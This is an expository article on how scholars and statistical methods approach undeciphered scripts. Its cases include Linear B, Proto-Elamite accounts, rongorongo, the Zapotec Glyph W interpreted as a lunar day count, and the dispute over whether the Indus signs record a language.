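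Ventris's real grid had gaps and mistakes. Chadwick (1970), who worked with Ventris on the decipherment, reproduces the version of 28 September 1951. Ventris named its rows and columns using several outside facts of varying strength. One sign was very common at the beginnings of words, which suggested a pure vowel, because a vowel inside a word usually follows a consonant and shares a sign with it (University of Cambridge). Ventris guessed that it was *a*. The other facts were the resemblance of some signs to Cypriot ones and the names of Amnisos and Knossos. He had looked for place names because certain words often appeared in the headings of tablets from Knossos.

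The two words in the table are also place names. The first is *ko-no-so*, Knossos, and its longer forms *ko-no-si-jo* and *ko-no-si-ja* mean "of Knossos". The second is *pa-i-to*, Phaistos. Signs 12 (*so*) and 05 (*to*) share a vowel, as the grid required.

Place names gave Ventris sounds but did not identify the language of the tablets. Knossos would have had much the same name whether the scribes spoke Greek or something else, just as *London* is *Londres* in French. The evidence for Greek came from ordinary words. Kober had identified a two-sign word that marked totals, using only its position in lists. With the sound values from Phaistos and Knossos, its masculine form, 05-12, reads *to-so*, which matches Greek *tosos*, "so much".

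Once the language was known to be Greek, its vocabulary supplied many more sign values and a way to check them. But the resulting spelling rules were loose. Scribes used one series of signs for both *l* and *r* and left out many consonants, so *ko-no* can represent *skhoinos*, "rope". Palaima discusses a critic, Young, who thought this flexibility had let Ventris and his followers delude themselves. The suspicion was reasonable, because looser spelling rules make it easier to find Greek in any string of syllables.

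The best evidence for Ventris's decipherment of Linear B was a held-out test, described in *PY Ta 641*, an online account of a tablet from Pylos. Ventris had not seen the tablet when he completed the decipherment, so he had not chosen his sound values to fit it. The tablet pairs words with drawings of vessels. When the archaeologist Carl Blegen applied Ventris's values to it, the word beside the three-legged cauldrons read *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods".

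### Accounts in Proto-Elamite

Proto-Elamite shows how far scholars can get without a recognizable place name like Knossos to start from. It survives on about 1,580 clay tablets, all of them accounts laid out rather like spreadsheets. Logan Born made the first large computational study of them in *Applications of Natural Language Processing to Archaeological Decipherment*. The transcriptions contain 35,496 signs, counting each group of repeated digits as one. They use 1,693 different sign names, 736 of which occur only once. Some specialists doubt that the script recorded speech. Its signs may have had agreed meanings without standing for particular words.

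Born used three methods to group the signs by their surroundings and looked for groups that all three found. One group consisted of five common signs, catalogued as M057, M066, M096, M218 and M371. In 1971, Piero Meriggi had included all five in a list of signs that might spell personal names by syllable. Because Meriggi had also worked from the signs' positions, the agreement confirms that the five signs are used in similar ways but adds little evidence that they represent syllables, and it doesn't show what sounds they might represent.

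Computers can also automate Kober's search for words with changing endings. Born's search of Proto-Elamite found several sets of sequences that resembled Kober's, but the scribes did not mark word boundaries, so an apparent ending may be a separate word. One set turned out to be different goods listed in similar entries. The better sets each involved only a few stems, whereas real grammatical endings should attach to many.

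Researchers have learned much more about the numbers. In 1978, the mathematician Jöran Friberg worked out the values of the digits from tablets whose last line gives a total. Suppose two entries have five and four small marks, and the total has one large mark and three small ones. The large mark must be worth six small ones, since 5 + 4 = 6 + 3. If the entries instead have five and seven small marks, and the total has one large mark and two small ones, the large mark is worth ten.

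Relabelling ambiguity is much less of a problem here, because swapping the values of the large and small marks would make the sums wrong. This reading depends on arithmetic and on the assumption that the last line is a total. That assumption is easy to test, because the same values have to work on other tablets. However, the sums fix only the ratios between marks, not how much grain a small mark stood for.

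The scribes had four main number systems and used some of the same marks in several of them. One large and one small mark make 11 in the system for counting animals, but 7 in the system for measuring grain. Of 8,011 undamaged numbers, 1,919 fit only one system, and 5,389 fit all four.

Born resolved some of these, in whole or in part in 24 texts, by checking which readings made the totals correct. For the rest, he trained a program that started with the unambiguous numbers, learned which signs tended to accompany each system, used this to label more numbers, and repeated the process. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 on 48 ambiguous numbers that specialists had settled by hand, compared with 0.60 for a standard version of the method. It would probably score lower on the whole corpus, since specialists could settle only the easier cases.

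Once scholars could read the numbers, they soon made discoveries about other signs. Several tablets record an amount of something represented by a plough sign, followed by an amount of grain, always in a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Scholars think the grain was seed. One tablet seemed to be an exception, because it had 128 units with the plough sign, which should have matched 51.2 units of grain, but the published transcription had 52. Born looked closely at the tablet and found that the last, broken sign was a fraction that the transcribers had misread. The corrected amount was 51.2, as the ratio predicted.

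On another tablet, 44 entries alternate between grain and one of two other signs. The amount of grain is always four times the number beside sign M376 and twice the number beside a sign that probably means "goat", so each M376 went with twice as much grain as each goat. M376 may have been a plough animal or a person of high status, but the ratio isn't enough to tell which.

The meanings of a few Proto-Elamite signs come from evidence outside the tablets. One sign resembles a sign for sheep and goats in proto-cuneiform, an early script of neighbouring Mesopotamia. Jacob Dahl started from this sign and worked out the signs for male, female, young and adult animals by studying which ones replaced each other in similar entries. His method resembles the use of the Linear B grid, because in both cases identifying one sign lets scholars work out the values of related signs. But Dahl worked out only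 what the signs mean, and nobody knows how the words sounded.

The language, if there is one, remains unidentified. Of the distinct three-sign sequences, 98% occur only once or twice, so methods based on frequency have little data to use. In 2022, François Desset and colleagues suggested trying sound values from Linear Elamite, a later script with some similar-looking signs. At least 700 years separate the two scripts, and there is no evidence that the older one stayed in use in between. Some of the resulting "names" contain improbable sequences such as *m-t*. Borrowing sound values from similar-looking letters also delayed the decipherment of Carian by a century. Born suspects that a fully automatic decipherment of the language may be impossible, but thinks that people can understand the accounts well without it.

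### A calendar nobody can read

Scholars have also recognised the content of one passage in rongorongo, the script of Easter Island. The German ethnologist Thomas Barthel identified three lines on the Mamari tablet as a lunar calendar. They contain a long series of crescents on either side of a sign for the full moon. A recurring group of signs, ending in a fish, divides the crescents into sections. The fish points upwards before the full moon and downwards after it.

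Barthel's identification rests on the moon's cycle and the old names of the nights, which visitors to the island wrote down. Eleven of the nights had only numbered names, *kokore* 1 to 6 before the full moon and *kokore* 1 to 5 after it. On the tablet, seven of the crescents have extra signs beside them, but one run of six and one run of five have none. This match makes the identification convincing, but it does not establish the sound of any sign, and nobody can read the lines aloud.

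The calendar is still useful for testing proposed readings because it is one of the few passages whose subject scholars know. Two proposed readings fail this test. In the 19th century, an islander named Metoro recited what he said were the texts of several tablets, but he read the calendar backwards and missed the full moon. The ethnographer Irina Fedorova later translated part of the same passage as a list of roots, tubers and yams, with no mention of the moon.

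### Recovering the layout of a message

To make this kind of structural recovery more systematic, Zenil and Uthamacumaran hid part of a record's layout and tested whether they could restore it from the signs alone (*Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, October 2026).

Their test case with a known answer was the Arecibo message, a string of 1,679 ones and zeros that astronomers broadcast into space in 1974. It forms a picture when arranged in 23 columns. At the right width, parts of the picture line up, so the whole should have a shorter description. The researchers tried every width from 10 to 100. At first, 11 wrongly scored best on their raw measure of complexity, because the measure was sensitive to the shape of the grid. When they compared each width with shuffled versions of the message, 23 stood out more than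 the best width did in any of 199 further shuffled messages. This shows that the layout can be recovered in principle, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work on a message with an unknown layout, where a researcher could not tell that the raw measure had failed.

The Phaistos Disc has 242 signs, divided by incised lines into 61 groups. Within a group, the measured information that each sign gives about the next is 3.24 bits. Much of that is due to chance, because the text is short and has 45 different signs. Shuffled versions averaged 2.52 bits, so only the difference, about 0.71 bits, is evidence of order in the text.

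They then trained a program on the dividing lines of one side and had it predict those on the other. Given one gap with a line and one without, it ranked the gap with the line higher 76% of the time in one direction and 86% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this accuracy came from repeated passages. When the researchers removed from the training side every pair of adjacent signs that also occurred on the test side, the figures fell to 70% and 80%. The signs therefore seem to be grouped in similar ways on both sides, beyond the copied phrases. The program cannot determine whether the groups are words, names or something else.

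The researchers found no sign that the disc's spiral shape carries extra information. For khipu, the knotted-cord records of the Andes, they hid which cord hung from which, then correctly identified 8.75% of the parent cords, against 7.87% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but of little practical use.

Their rongorongo experiment supported a consistent reading direction but didn't show which direction it was. The text was more predictable when all the lines ran the same way, at 8.117 bits per sign, than when the researchers reversed lines at random, at 8.221 bits. But reversing every line gave 8.115 bits, practically the same as the original. Similarly, alternation can separate vowels from consonants without showing which group is which.

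The word "geometric" in the title fits the Arecibo test better than most of the others. For the ancient scripts, the program mainly recovered dividing lines and line breaks that editors had already marked in transcriptions. Zenil and Uthamacumaran are clear that none of this is decipherment, and they propose a separate test for anyone who claims to have a key. Its score is

gain = L₀(text) − [L(key) + L(text | outside corpus, key)].

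Here, L₀(text) is the number of bits needed to encode some held-out text without the key, L(key) is the number needed to write the key down, and the last term is the number needed to encode the text using the key and a corpus in the proposed language. A key scores above zero only if it saves more bits than it takes to write down, which penalises readings with many special rules. The test requires a corpus from outside the script, and the researchers have not yet applied it to any script. They add that the held-out text must not be used to choose the language or the key.

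## How was the Zapotec sign called Glyph W interpreted?

Glyph W is a sign in the Zapotec script of southern Mexico, which nobody can fully read. It comes after dates on stone monuments at Monte Albán, an ancient city in Oaxaca, and usually has a number after it. In *A Lunar Day Count at Monte Alban*, published in *Latin American Antiquity*, Justeson and Lowry (2026) concluded that the number shows how many evenings the moon had been visible since the last new moon. They worked this out from the Zapotec calendar, which colonial documents describe, and the length of the lunar month.

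### A mostly unread script

Scribes in Oaxaca used the Zapotec script for about 1,500 years, starting around 600 BCE. According to Urcid's *Zapotec Writing*, it seems to have mixed signs for words with signs for syllables, and it probably recorded an early form of today's Zapotecan languages. Scribes gradually stopped using it to spell out sounds, except in the names of people and places.

Javier Urcid also compiled the standard study of the script, which the Maya specialist Stephen Houston reviewed in *Verily unmolested by the unknown* (Times Higher Education, 2002). Many signs occur only once, or too rarely for anyone to study how scribes used them. Most may be word-signs with no clue to their sound. Scholars of Maya had a Spanish bishop's table matching glyphs to Spanish letters, but nothing similar exists for Zapotec signs outside the calendar. Urcid wrote only that the phonetic side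 of the script "might be deciphered" with more texts and better knowledge of the Zapotec language, and Houston emphasized the word "might".

The calendar signs are easier to interpret. The Mexican archaeologist Alfonso Caso recognised them in the 1920s because calendars across the region combined 20 signs with 13 numbers (Noticonquista, 2020). In the 16th century, the friar Juan de Córdova wrote down the Zapotec names of the 20 days. Two days that neighbouring peoples called Dog and Eagle were Knot and Corn in Zapotec, and the scribes of Monte Albán drew a knot and a corncob for them. This is good evidence that the script recorded Zapotec.

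Outside the calendar, specialists can read the same signs in very different ways. According to the University of Michigan's *Origins of Hieroglyphic Writing*, the archaeologist Joyce Marcus identifies visitors shown in some carvings at Monte Albán as ambassadors from the city of Teotihuacan. Beside one of them are a building and a road with footprints, which she takes as a picture of his departure. But in 16th-century Zapotec, *yoho* meant "house", *neza* meant "road" and *yohoneza* meant "traveller", so the signs may instead spell the man's name.

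John Justeson and the linguist Terrence Kaufman go further and claim that the texts can be read in Zapotec. According to Pre-Columbian Society's *Talk May 2026* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Justeson, this became possible because Kaufman reconstructed proto-Zapotecan, the common ancestor of the Zapotecan languages, and calendar patterns provided a starting point in place of a bilingual text. They interpret one sentence on a carved slab, catalogued as J-14, to mean that two named people were seated five times, presumably in a ceremony.

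Such readings are hard to check. Specialists identified the sign for "seated" by its resemblance to Maya glyphs. In 1986, Justeson read a passage on another stone with the subject before the verb, the wrong order for Zapotec. Kaufman objected that a Zapotec verb also needs a marker in front of it, and none was there. They now read the sign as a participle, one of the few in Zapotec that need no marker. The new reading fits the grammar better, but a method that allows such revisions needs a held-out test. Justeson and Lowry cite a 2011 conference paper for the grammatical analysis.

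### Two calendars

The Zapotecs used two calendars at once. One paired the numbers 1 to 13 with 20 day names, and both the number and the name advanced every day. 1 Jaguar followed 12 Soaproot and 13 Reed, because the numbers restarted after 13 while the names continued. Since 13 and 20 have no common factor greater than 1, a combination such as 2 Face returned only after 13 × 20 = 260 days.

The other calendar was a year of exactly 365 days, with 18 months of 20 days and five extra days. In colonial times, the Zapotecs named each year after its first day. The year 12 Earthquake therefore began on the day 12 Earthquake, and its fourth day was 2 Face. Because day names repeated every 260 days, 2 Face fell again on day 264.

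A date in the 260-day calendar together with a year name narrows an event to one or two days in a 52-year round of 18,980 days. Both calendars then start again together. The inscriptions do not show which round they belong to, just as "'26" does not show the century.

### Three proposals that failed

Scribes wrote the number after Glyph W with bars for fives and dots for ones. The known numbers range from 2 to 20.

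Caso first thought Glyph W was another day name. He abandoned this reading when two more stones were found with the numbers 18 and 14 after the glyph, since day names take numbers only up to 13. He then suggested that it gave the day within a 20-day month. Gordon Whittaker later proposed that it showed which of the twenty 13-day periods in the 260-day calendar a date belonged to.

Caso's two stones, now catalogued as M-21 and D-142, refute both of these later proposals. Both have the date 2 Face, one with the number 18 and the other with 14. But 2 Face always falls in the same 13-day period, and its two positions in a year are exactly 13 months apart, so it falls on the same day of the month both times. Whittaker avoided the problem by treating the slightly different forms of Glyph W on the two stones as separate signs.

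Munro Edmonson described the sign as "month in general", which is unclear. If he meant that it numbered the months, two slabs are a problem. One is dated 11 Reed and the other 12 Jaguar, the next day in the 260-day calendar, both in a year called 6 Earthquake. The dates should be in the same month or 13 months apart, but their Glyph W numbers are 5 and 8.

### The length of the cycle

Justeson and Lowry started from the more general idea that the number goes up by one each day and restarts after a fixed period. They estimated this period from two texts with several dates each, treating M-21 and D-142 as a single text.

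| Stone | Date | Position in the year | Number after Glyph W |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-14 | 10 Reed | day 162 of 5 Soaproot | 2 |
| J-14 | 5 Soaproot | day 261 of 5 Soaproot | 10 |
| J-14 | 11 Reed | day 97 of 6 Earthquake | 5 |
| M-21 | 2 Face | day 4 of 12 Earthquake | 18 |
| D-142 | 2 Face | day 264 of 12 Earthquake | 14 |

The number on J-14 goes from 2 to 10 in 99 days. It must have returned to 2 eight days before the later date, 91 days after the earlier one, so 91 days should be a whole number of cycles. The same reasoning gives 206 and 297 days for the other pairs of dates on J-14. On the monoliths M-21 and D-142, the number drops from 18 to 14 in 260 days. It would return to 18 four days later, so 264 days should also be a whole number of cycles.

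The researchers tried 7,401 possible lengths, from 18 to 92 days in steps of 0.01 days, and ranked them by how well they fitted each text. Five of them ranked in the top 5% for both texts. The table also shows how far 91 and 264 days are from a whole number of cycles of each length.

| Cycle (days) | Average rank | Difference between the two texts' estimates | Misfit to 91 days | Misfit to 264 days |
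|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.69 | 37.5 | 1.23% | 2.4 days | 2.4 days |
| 23.15 | 3.5 | 4.93% | 1.6 days | 9.4 days |
| 26.46 | 63.5 | 0.30% | 11.6 days | 0.6 days |
| 29.525 | 31.5 | 0.88% | 2.4 days | 1.7 days |
| 50.93 | 65.5 | 4.91% | 10.9 days | 9.4 days |

The cycle of about 23.1 days had by far the best average rank, and the two texts agreed most closely on a cycle of about 26.5 days. Justeson and Lowry chose 29.525 days, which came second on both measures and had the smallest average misfit to the 91- and 264-day intervals. That length is also very close to the average lunar month of 29.5306 days.

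That closeness is partly luck, because it depends on how the two estimates were weighted. The estimate from J-14 was 29.59 days and the one from the monoliths was 29.33. The researchers gave J-14 three times the weight because it supplied three of the four intervals. An unweighted average would be 29.46 days.

The count also fits the real lunar month only loosely. Three lunar months last 88.6 days, 2.4 days less than 91, and nine last 265.8 days, 1.8 days more than 264. If the count had followed the average month exactly, the number beside 5 Soaproot would be about 12 instead of 10, and D-142 would also have about 12 instead of 14.

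### How much the statistics show

The ranks are of limited use for choosing between cycles, because a single interval fits any cycle that divides it evenly. The monoliths therefore fit cycles of 264 ÷ 3 days, 264 ÷ 4 days and so on up to 264 ÷ 14 days equally well. Cycles of 24 and 26.4 days rank above 29.33 days only because the search moved in steps of 0.01 days and could not exactly match 264 ÷ 9, which is 29.333...

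On its own, J-14 favours a cycle of 22.86 days over the month. That cycle fits all three of its intervals to within half a day, the best result of the 7,401 lengths tested. The researchers would still choose the month if they had only J-14, because it is the only candidate with an obvious meaning.

Combining the two texts makes the case stronger. A 22.86-day cycle misses the monoliths' interval by ten days. If we allow a misfit of up to 2.5 days on each of the four intervals, the only cycle lengths that work are about 18.7 days and 29.5 to 29.6 days. Another slab, J-13, has the number 20, which rules out the shorter cycle. However, a tolerance of 2.5 days is generous, and no length would work with a tolerance of two days.

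If the numbers had nothing to do with the moon, each interval would have about a one-in-six chance of coming within 2.4 days of a whole number of lunar months, and the three independent intervals would have about a 1 in 230 chance of all doing so. But Justeson and Lowry could have used an alternative placement for each of the dates 11 Reed and 2 Face, and allowing for those raises the chance to roughly 1 in 60.

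This is reasonable evidence for a lunar interpretation of Glyph W, but only because the lunar month was an obvious cycle to test. If any length between 20 and 92 days had counted as a discovery, finding one that fitted would be much less surprising. The intervals are compatible with a lunar month and rule out many other cycles, but nobody would have settled on 29.5 days from the ranks alone.

Justeson first arrived at the lunar hypothesis in 1994, while testing cycle lengths on J-14. If he had not yet compared it with the monoliths, they were a small held-out test of it. The lunar month fits their interval to within 1.8 days, and a fit that close would happen by chance about one time in eight.

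### From the moon to the year

The lunar count can help show which 52-year round a date belongs to. A round of 18,980 days is about eight days short of 643 lunar months, so when the same date returns after 52 years, the moon is at a different phase. Justeson and Lowry used this difference to arrange seven dates from the monuments into a series about 275 years long. They then looked for times in history when the series matched the moon's phases.

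This required knowing when people at Monte Albán could first have seen each new crescent. Lowry took the positions of the sun and moon from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and applied a rule for when a young crescent is bright enough and high enough to see. The rule is based on a visibility model that had accounted for 206 of 209 ancient Babylonian sightings. The calculated first sightings were always 29 or 30 days apart.

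The dates on the monuments do not fit these sightings exactly, so the researchers made two allowances of one day each:

- According to Córdova, the Zapotecs changed the date in the 260-day calendar at noon. An event in the afternoon would therefore already have the next day's date, although the lunar count would not go up until that evening.
- Clouds could hide the crescent on the first possible evening, so that the count started a day late.

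They rejected any placement that put a date more than two days off or required the count to begin before the crescent was visible. Seven placements between 650 and 50 BCE passed. The earliest began in 580 BCE and the latest in 467 BCE, and archaeological evidence could not exclude any of the seven.

To choose among the seven placements, Justeson and Lowry used the colonial calendar. Records from 1695 imply that a 52-year round began on 4 March 1659. If the Zapotecs had never adjusted their calendar, counting back from that day in steps of 18,980 days should reach the start of a round in the correct placement. None fits exactly. The closest is off by 516.46 days, and the next closest by about 8,806.

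The researchers explain the 516 days by calendar reforms. The Aztecs sometimes shifted the 260-day calendar by repeating its last 20 days at the end of a round, and other communities in central Mexico seem to have done something similar. Twenty-six such shifts make 520 days. They would have to fit into 36 rounds, which is three more than the number that would best keep the calendar in step with the seasons. The next candidate would need 440 shifts, which is impossible. The chosen placement runs from 496 to 221 BCE in the article's astronomical numbering, which has a year 0, or 497 to 222 BCE in the usual numbering.

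Justeson and Lowry do not explain the difference between 516.46 and 520. If the Zapotecs shifted their calendar only in steps of 20 days, the total should be a multiple of 20. The allowances for afternoon events and late sightings could account for a day or two of the gap, but three and a half days is a problem for the exact dates, and perhaps for the placement itself.

The colonial calendar is better evidence for choosing between the placements than for confirming the lunar reading. With at most one 20-day shift per round, any total up to 720 days would have been possible. If the seven offsets had been scattered at random over a 52-year round, the chance of at least one falling in that range would be nearly one in four.

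### What the result depends on

The lunar reading and the dates rest on several premises, some of them better supported than others.

- The Zapotecs already named years after their first day in the fifth century BCE. The evidence for this practice is about 2,000 years later.
- M-21 and D-142 form one text. D-142 has no year name of its own, so without this premise there is no 264-day interval. Urcid treats the stones as separate texts. Justeson and Lowry reply that their signs together match almost the whole inscription on a third stone, and that neither shared passage occurs anywhere else.
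- The date 5 Soaproot on J-14 is day 261 of its year, when several Mesoamerican communities held ceremonies for the return of the day that named the year. The other two dates are on day 162 of the same year and day 97 of the next. Placing the last one on day 357 gives a worse fit, so the fit itself is part of the argument for day 97.
- Day 1 of the count was the first visible crescent, as in the Maya lunar count. The intervals hardly test this, because adding the same number to every count leaves them unchanged, a milder form of relabelling ambiguity. If the count had started at full moon, the same series would match different years.

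Hundreds of Maya inscriptions include a count of days within the lunar month, which also makes it more plausible that Glyph W is such a count on Zapotec monuments. But the oldest Maya example that Justeson and Lowry accept as secure is from 361 CE, more than 850 years after their earliest Zapotec date.

Other examples of Glyph W add less evidence than their number suggests. Slab J-10 and the pair D-139 and D-140 each have a single date with Glyph W, so the researchers could choose the round, and in principle the position within the year, that best matched the moon. For J-13, the lunar count gives 19, close to the 20 on the stone, but the researchers also chose this placement to fit.

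A count that ran through the whole month should also go above 20 about a third of the time, but no such number survives. Three examples of Glyph W are upside down and have no number. Justeson and Lowry suggest that these marked either the nights without a visible moon or every day from the 21st onwards. The second reading would explain the missing high numbers, but it is a guess based on three examples.

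Even if the lunar reading is correct, it does not establish how Glyph W was pronounced or what the rest of an inscription means. According to the University of Michigan, Marcus reads the text on D-139 and D-140 as recording that a first-born son named 8 Water took office in the year 4 Lightning, with no mention of the moon. Justeson and Lowry interpret the same text as including a date on the fourth evening of the moon. Both readings could be right, since one concerns the event and the other its date.

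No one seems to have published a reply to the article yet. A newly found text with two or more legible dates and Glyph W numbers would be a much better test of the lunar reading than the existing stones, because the reading predicts how far apart the numbers should be to within a few days.

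## Can statistics show that signs record a language or that a reading is right?

Justeson and Lowry could start from colonial descriptions of the Zapotec calendar, but researchers who study the Indus signs have nothing comparable. The Indus civilization flourished between about 2600 and 1900 BCE in what is now Pakistan and north-western India. Nobody has found a bilingual inscription, nobody knows what language its people spoke, and some scholars doubt that the signs are writing. Researchers have therefore relied on statistics, both to argue that the signs record a language and to defend particular readings.

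### Short texts and rare signs

About 4,000 objects with Indus inscriptions survive, including stamp seals, small tablets and pottery. A typical text has four or five signs, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Counts of the different signs range from about 400 to nearly 700, partly because scholars disagree about which similar marks are the same sign. As Sinha, Izhar and colleagues (2010) explain in *Network analysis of a corpus of undeciphered Indus civilization inscriptions*, that is too many signs for an alphabet or a syllabary. Scripts that mix word-signs with syllable-signs, such as Sumerian cuneiform, have sign counts in this range.

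In 2004, Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* that Indus signs do not record a language. In their view, the texts are too short and lack the long stock phrases of other ancient writing, and too many signs occur only once. They thought the signs worked more like heraldry, perhaps as religious or political symbols. Several specialists, including the Indus scholar Asko Parpola and the archaeologist Massimo Vidale, published detailed rebuttals.

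Whether signs record a language may not be a yes-or-no question. Sinha and colleagues point out that early writing systems usually began as records of livestock, rations or land, and took centuries to express speech well.

### Conditional entropy

The best-known statistical reply to Farmer, Sproat and Witzel came in 2009, when Rao, Yadav and colleagues published *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script* in the journal *Science*. They measured conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next sign for someone who knows the current one:

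H = −Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j | i) log₂ P(j | i)

Here, P(i) is how often the current sign is i, and P(j | i) is how often j comes next when it is.

Suppose a corpus has eight inscriptions of two signs each. Three are ▲●, three are ▲■ and two are ◆●. After ▲, the next sign is ● or ■ equally often, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. After ◆, the next sign is always ●, so the uncertainty is 0. Since ▲ comes first in six of the eight inscriptions, the conditional entropy is 6/8 × 1 + 2/8 × 0 = 0.75 bits. This value would be the same whether ▲ was a syllable, a word or the badge of a guild.

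Conditional entropy is zero if each sign can be followed by only one sign, and highest if every sign is always equally likely to come next. Languages fall in between, because grammar and vocabulary restrict the next word or letter without fully determining it.

Rao and colleagues compared 1,548 lines of Indus text, containing about 7,000 signs, with English, Sanskrit, Old Tamil, Sumerian, human DNA, bacterial proteins and a computer program written in Fortran. They also invented two systems to represent non-linguistic signs. In one, any sign could follow any other with equal probability, and in the other, the signs had a completely rigid order. The rigid system was meant to resemble the emblems of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones, which seem to follow the gods' ranks.

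The conditional entropy of the Indus signs fell between that of English letters and English words, close to that of Sumerian and Old Tamil. DNA and proteins had higher conditional entropy, and Fortran had lower. The researchers concluded that this made it more likely that the signs represent a language, but they did not claim it as proof.

### Stripes in the jungle

Sproat called the result "useless". He objected in 2010 that no real system of emblems resembles either of the two invented ones, so falling between them is unremarkable. He also generated signs independently at random, making some much more common than others, and their conditional entropy fell in the same range as that of languages. Uneven frequencies alone make the next sign easier to guess. With four equally common signs, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If their frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it drops to 1.75 bits, even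 though knowing the previous sign doesn't help.

Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010) answered in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language* that they had never treated conditional entropy as sufficient. They extended the measurement from pairs of signs to blocks of up to six. The Indus signs still resembled languages, whereas Sproat's random signs, they said, would not. They also listed other properties that the Indus signs share with scripts:

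- The texts run in lines and usually from right to left. On one pot, for example, a sign overlaps the one to its right.
- Scribes modified signs with small added marks and joined some signs together.
- A few signs are very common and many are rare, and some prefer the beginning or end of a text.
- The signs occur on many kinds of object, and texts found in Mesopotamia and the Persian Gulf put familiar signs in unusual orders.

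They thought a non-linguistic system with all these properties would be highly unusual. In their analogy, someone who glimpses stripes in a jungle should become more confident that there is a tiger, although it could be a zebra.

How much more confident depends on how common zebras are. In the terms of probability theory,

odds of language after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | language) / P(evidence | no language).

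Suppose a set of unread signs is equally likely to record a language or to be a system of emblems, and every written language shows some pattern. If half of all emblem systems show it too, finding it in the signs raises the odds that they record a language to 2 to 1. If nine in ten emblem systems show it, the odds rise only to 10 to 9. Rao and colleagues had plenty of text from languages, but DNA, proteins and Fortran provide little evidence of how often ancient emblems show the pattern.

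To fill that gap, Sproat gathered more non-linguistic systems, including totem poles, the carved symbols of the Picts in early medieval Scotland, and weather forecast icons, for *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014). He proposed a different measure, based on how often a sign that recurs within a text is repeated immediately. This measure grouped the Indus signs with the non-linguistic systems. Rao and others disputed that result too.

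### SIGIL, a system of emblems without a language

Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, tried to build a non-linguistic sign system that would resemble writing on statistical measures. The system, SIGIL, consists of 3,000 texts from an imaginary administration. A text can name a god and the god's epithets, a guild and a rank, and some goods with tally marks, followed by a closing emblem. Most of these parts are optional. One five-sign text has the god Tortoise-Flood, the potters' guild, grain, one tally mark and a closing emblem, and it entitles a potter under that god's protection to one measure of grain.

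Every SIGIL text therefore has a meaning, which Raghavendra's program stores beside it. But no sign stands for a sound or a word, and no text records a sentence. The distinction is subtle, since a person could read the signs for "grain" and "one" aloud in any language, as we do with numerals. It matters for decipherment because there is no language to recover.

The program tends to reuse signs it has already used often, which produces a few common signs and many rare ones. It also joins some frequent pairs into single signs. Its output resembles the Indus texts on many of the reported measures.

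| Measure | Indus signs | SIGIL |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a text | about 4.5 signs | 4.6 signs |
| Different signs that make up 80% of first signs | 82 | 39 |
| Different signs that make up 80% of last signs | 23 | 10 |
| Effective number of choices for the next sign, without context | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| The same, given the previous sign | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| Adjacent pairs that also occur in the reverse order | 14.8% | 14.5% |
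| The same, after shuffling the signs within each text | 33.8% | 46.7% |

Sinha and colleagues took the scarcity of reversed sign pairs as evidence of grammar in the Indus texts. Reversed pairs are also scarce in SIGIL, but there the reason is that gods come before their epithets and goods before their tally marks. Shuffling is a good test of whether sign order is random, but it doesn't distinguish a sentence from an orderly list of emblems.

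SIGIL's conditional entropy also falls between that of English letters and that of English words, where Rao and colleagues had placed the Indus signs. For blocks of six signs, its entropy is close to that of English words, so it is a better counterexample than Sproat's independent random signs. Another published method, designed to identify the Pictish symbols as writing, classified SIGIL as "writing: syllables". It also classified completely random signs as writing and sequences of English words as letters.

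For a more formal score, Raghavendra compiled a register of 54 statistical methods from the literature on the Indus signs before testing anything. He included a method in the exact scoring only if he could reproduce its published Indus result and its authors had stated a clear decision rule. Six methods qualified, and SIGIL got the same verdict as the Indus signs on all six.

None of the six results was evidence that the Indus signs record a language, so six out of six is less impressive than it sounds. Three of the methods test whether a standard model of word frequencies fits the signs, and the models fit neither corpus. Two belong to a single procedure for inferring the direction of writing, which correctly gives right to left for both corpora but doesn't test for language. The sixth, Sproat's repetition measure, is the only one that sorts systems into linguistic and non-linguistic, and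 it classes both as non-linguistic. Conditional entropy is not among the six because Rao and colleagues gave no cut-off for it. The looser resemblances in the table bear more directly on the dispute, although nobody has defined how close two systems must be to count as a match.

Raghavendra also designed SIGIL with the published statistics in mind. This is legitimate for a counterexample, since one non-language with the supposedly linguistic pattern is enough to show that the pattern does not require a language. The classifier labelled SIGIL as syllabic writing under all 27 combinations of settings he tried. But SIGIL is one invented system, and he says it gives no estimate of how often real emblem systems show the same pattern. It therefore does not refute Rao and colleagues' probabilistic argument, but that frequency is the most important number in the argument and is still unknown.

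### A comparison that seems to point the other way

Four months before Raghavendra, Nair (2026) reported in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* that emblem systems do not match the Indus signs. Nair turned the arguments of Farmer, Sproat and Witzel into four measurements and applied them to 1,916 different Indus inscriptions. He made the same measurements on the output of two programs, one imitating heraldry and the other an administrative code. In the table, positional rigidity measures how strongly common signs tend to appear at the beginning, middle or end of a text, with 0 meaning no such tendency.

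| Measure | Indus signs | Heraldic program | Administrative program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 4.4 signs | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Repeated five-sign sequences | 43 | 26 | 9 |
| Signs that occur only once | 33% | 10% | 44% |
| Positional rigidity | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The heraldic program did not match the Indus signs on any of the four measures. The administrative program varied more from run to run, and its range included the Indus values for length and five-sign sequences but not for the other two measures. Nair also compared seven real non-linguistic systems, none of which matched the Indus signs on every measure. A large collection of modern descriptions of coats of arms had exactly the same positional rigidity as the Indus signs, but every one of its signs occurred more than once.

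This is not evidence for a language, because Nair did not measure any written language in the same way, and one might have matched the Indus signs no better than the coats of arms did. Some of the mismatches also come from the programs. Nair set them to produce texts of the same average length as the Indus ones, and they fell slightly short, so the difference in length is not evidence about heraldry. The repeated sequences do weaken the claim that the Indus texts lack stock phrases, although an administrative code can have stock phrases too.

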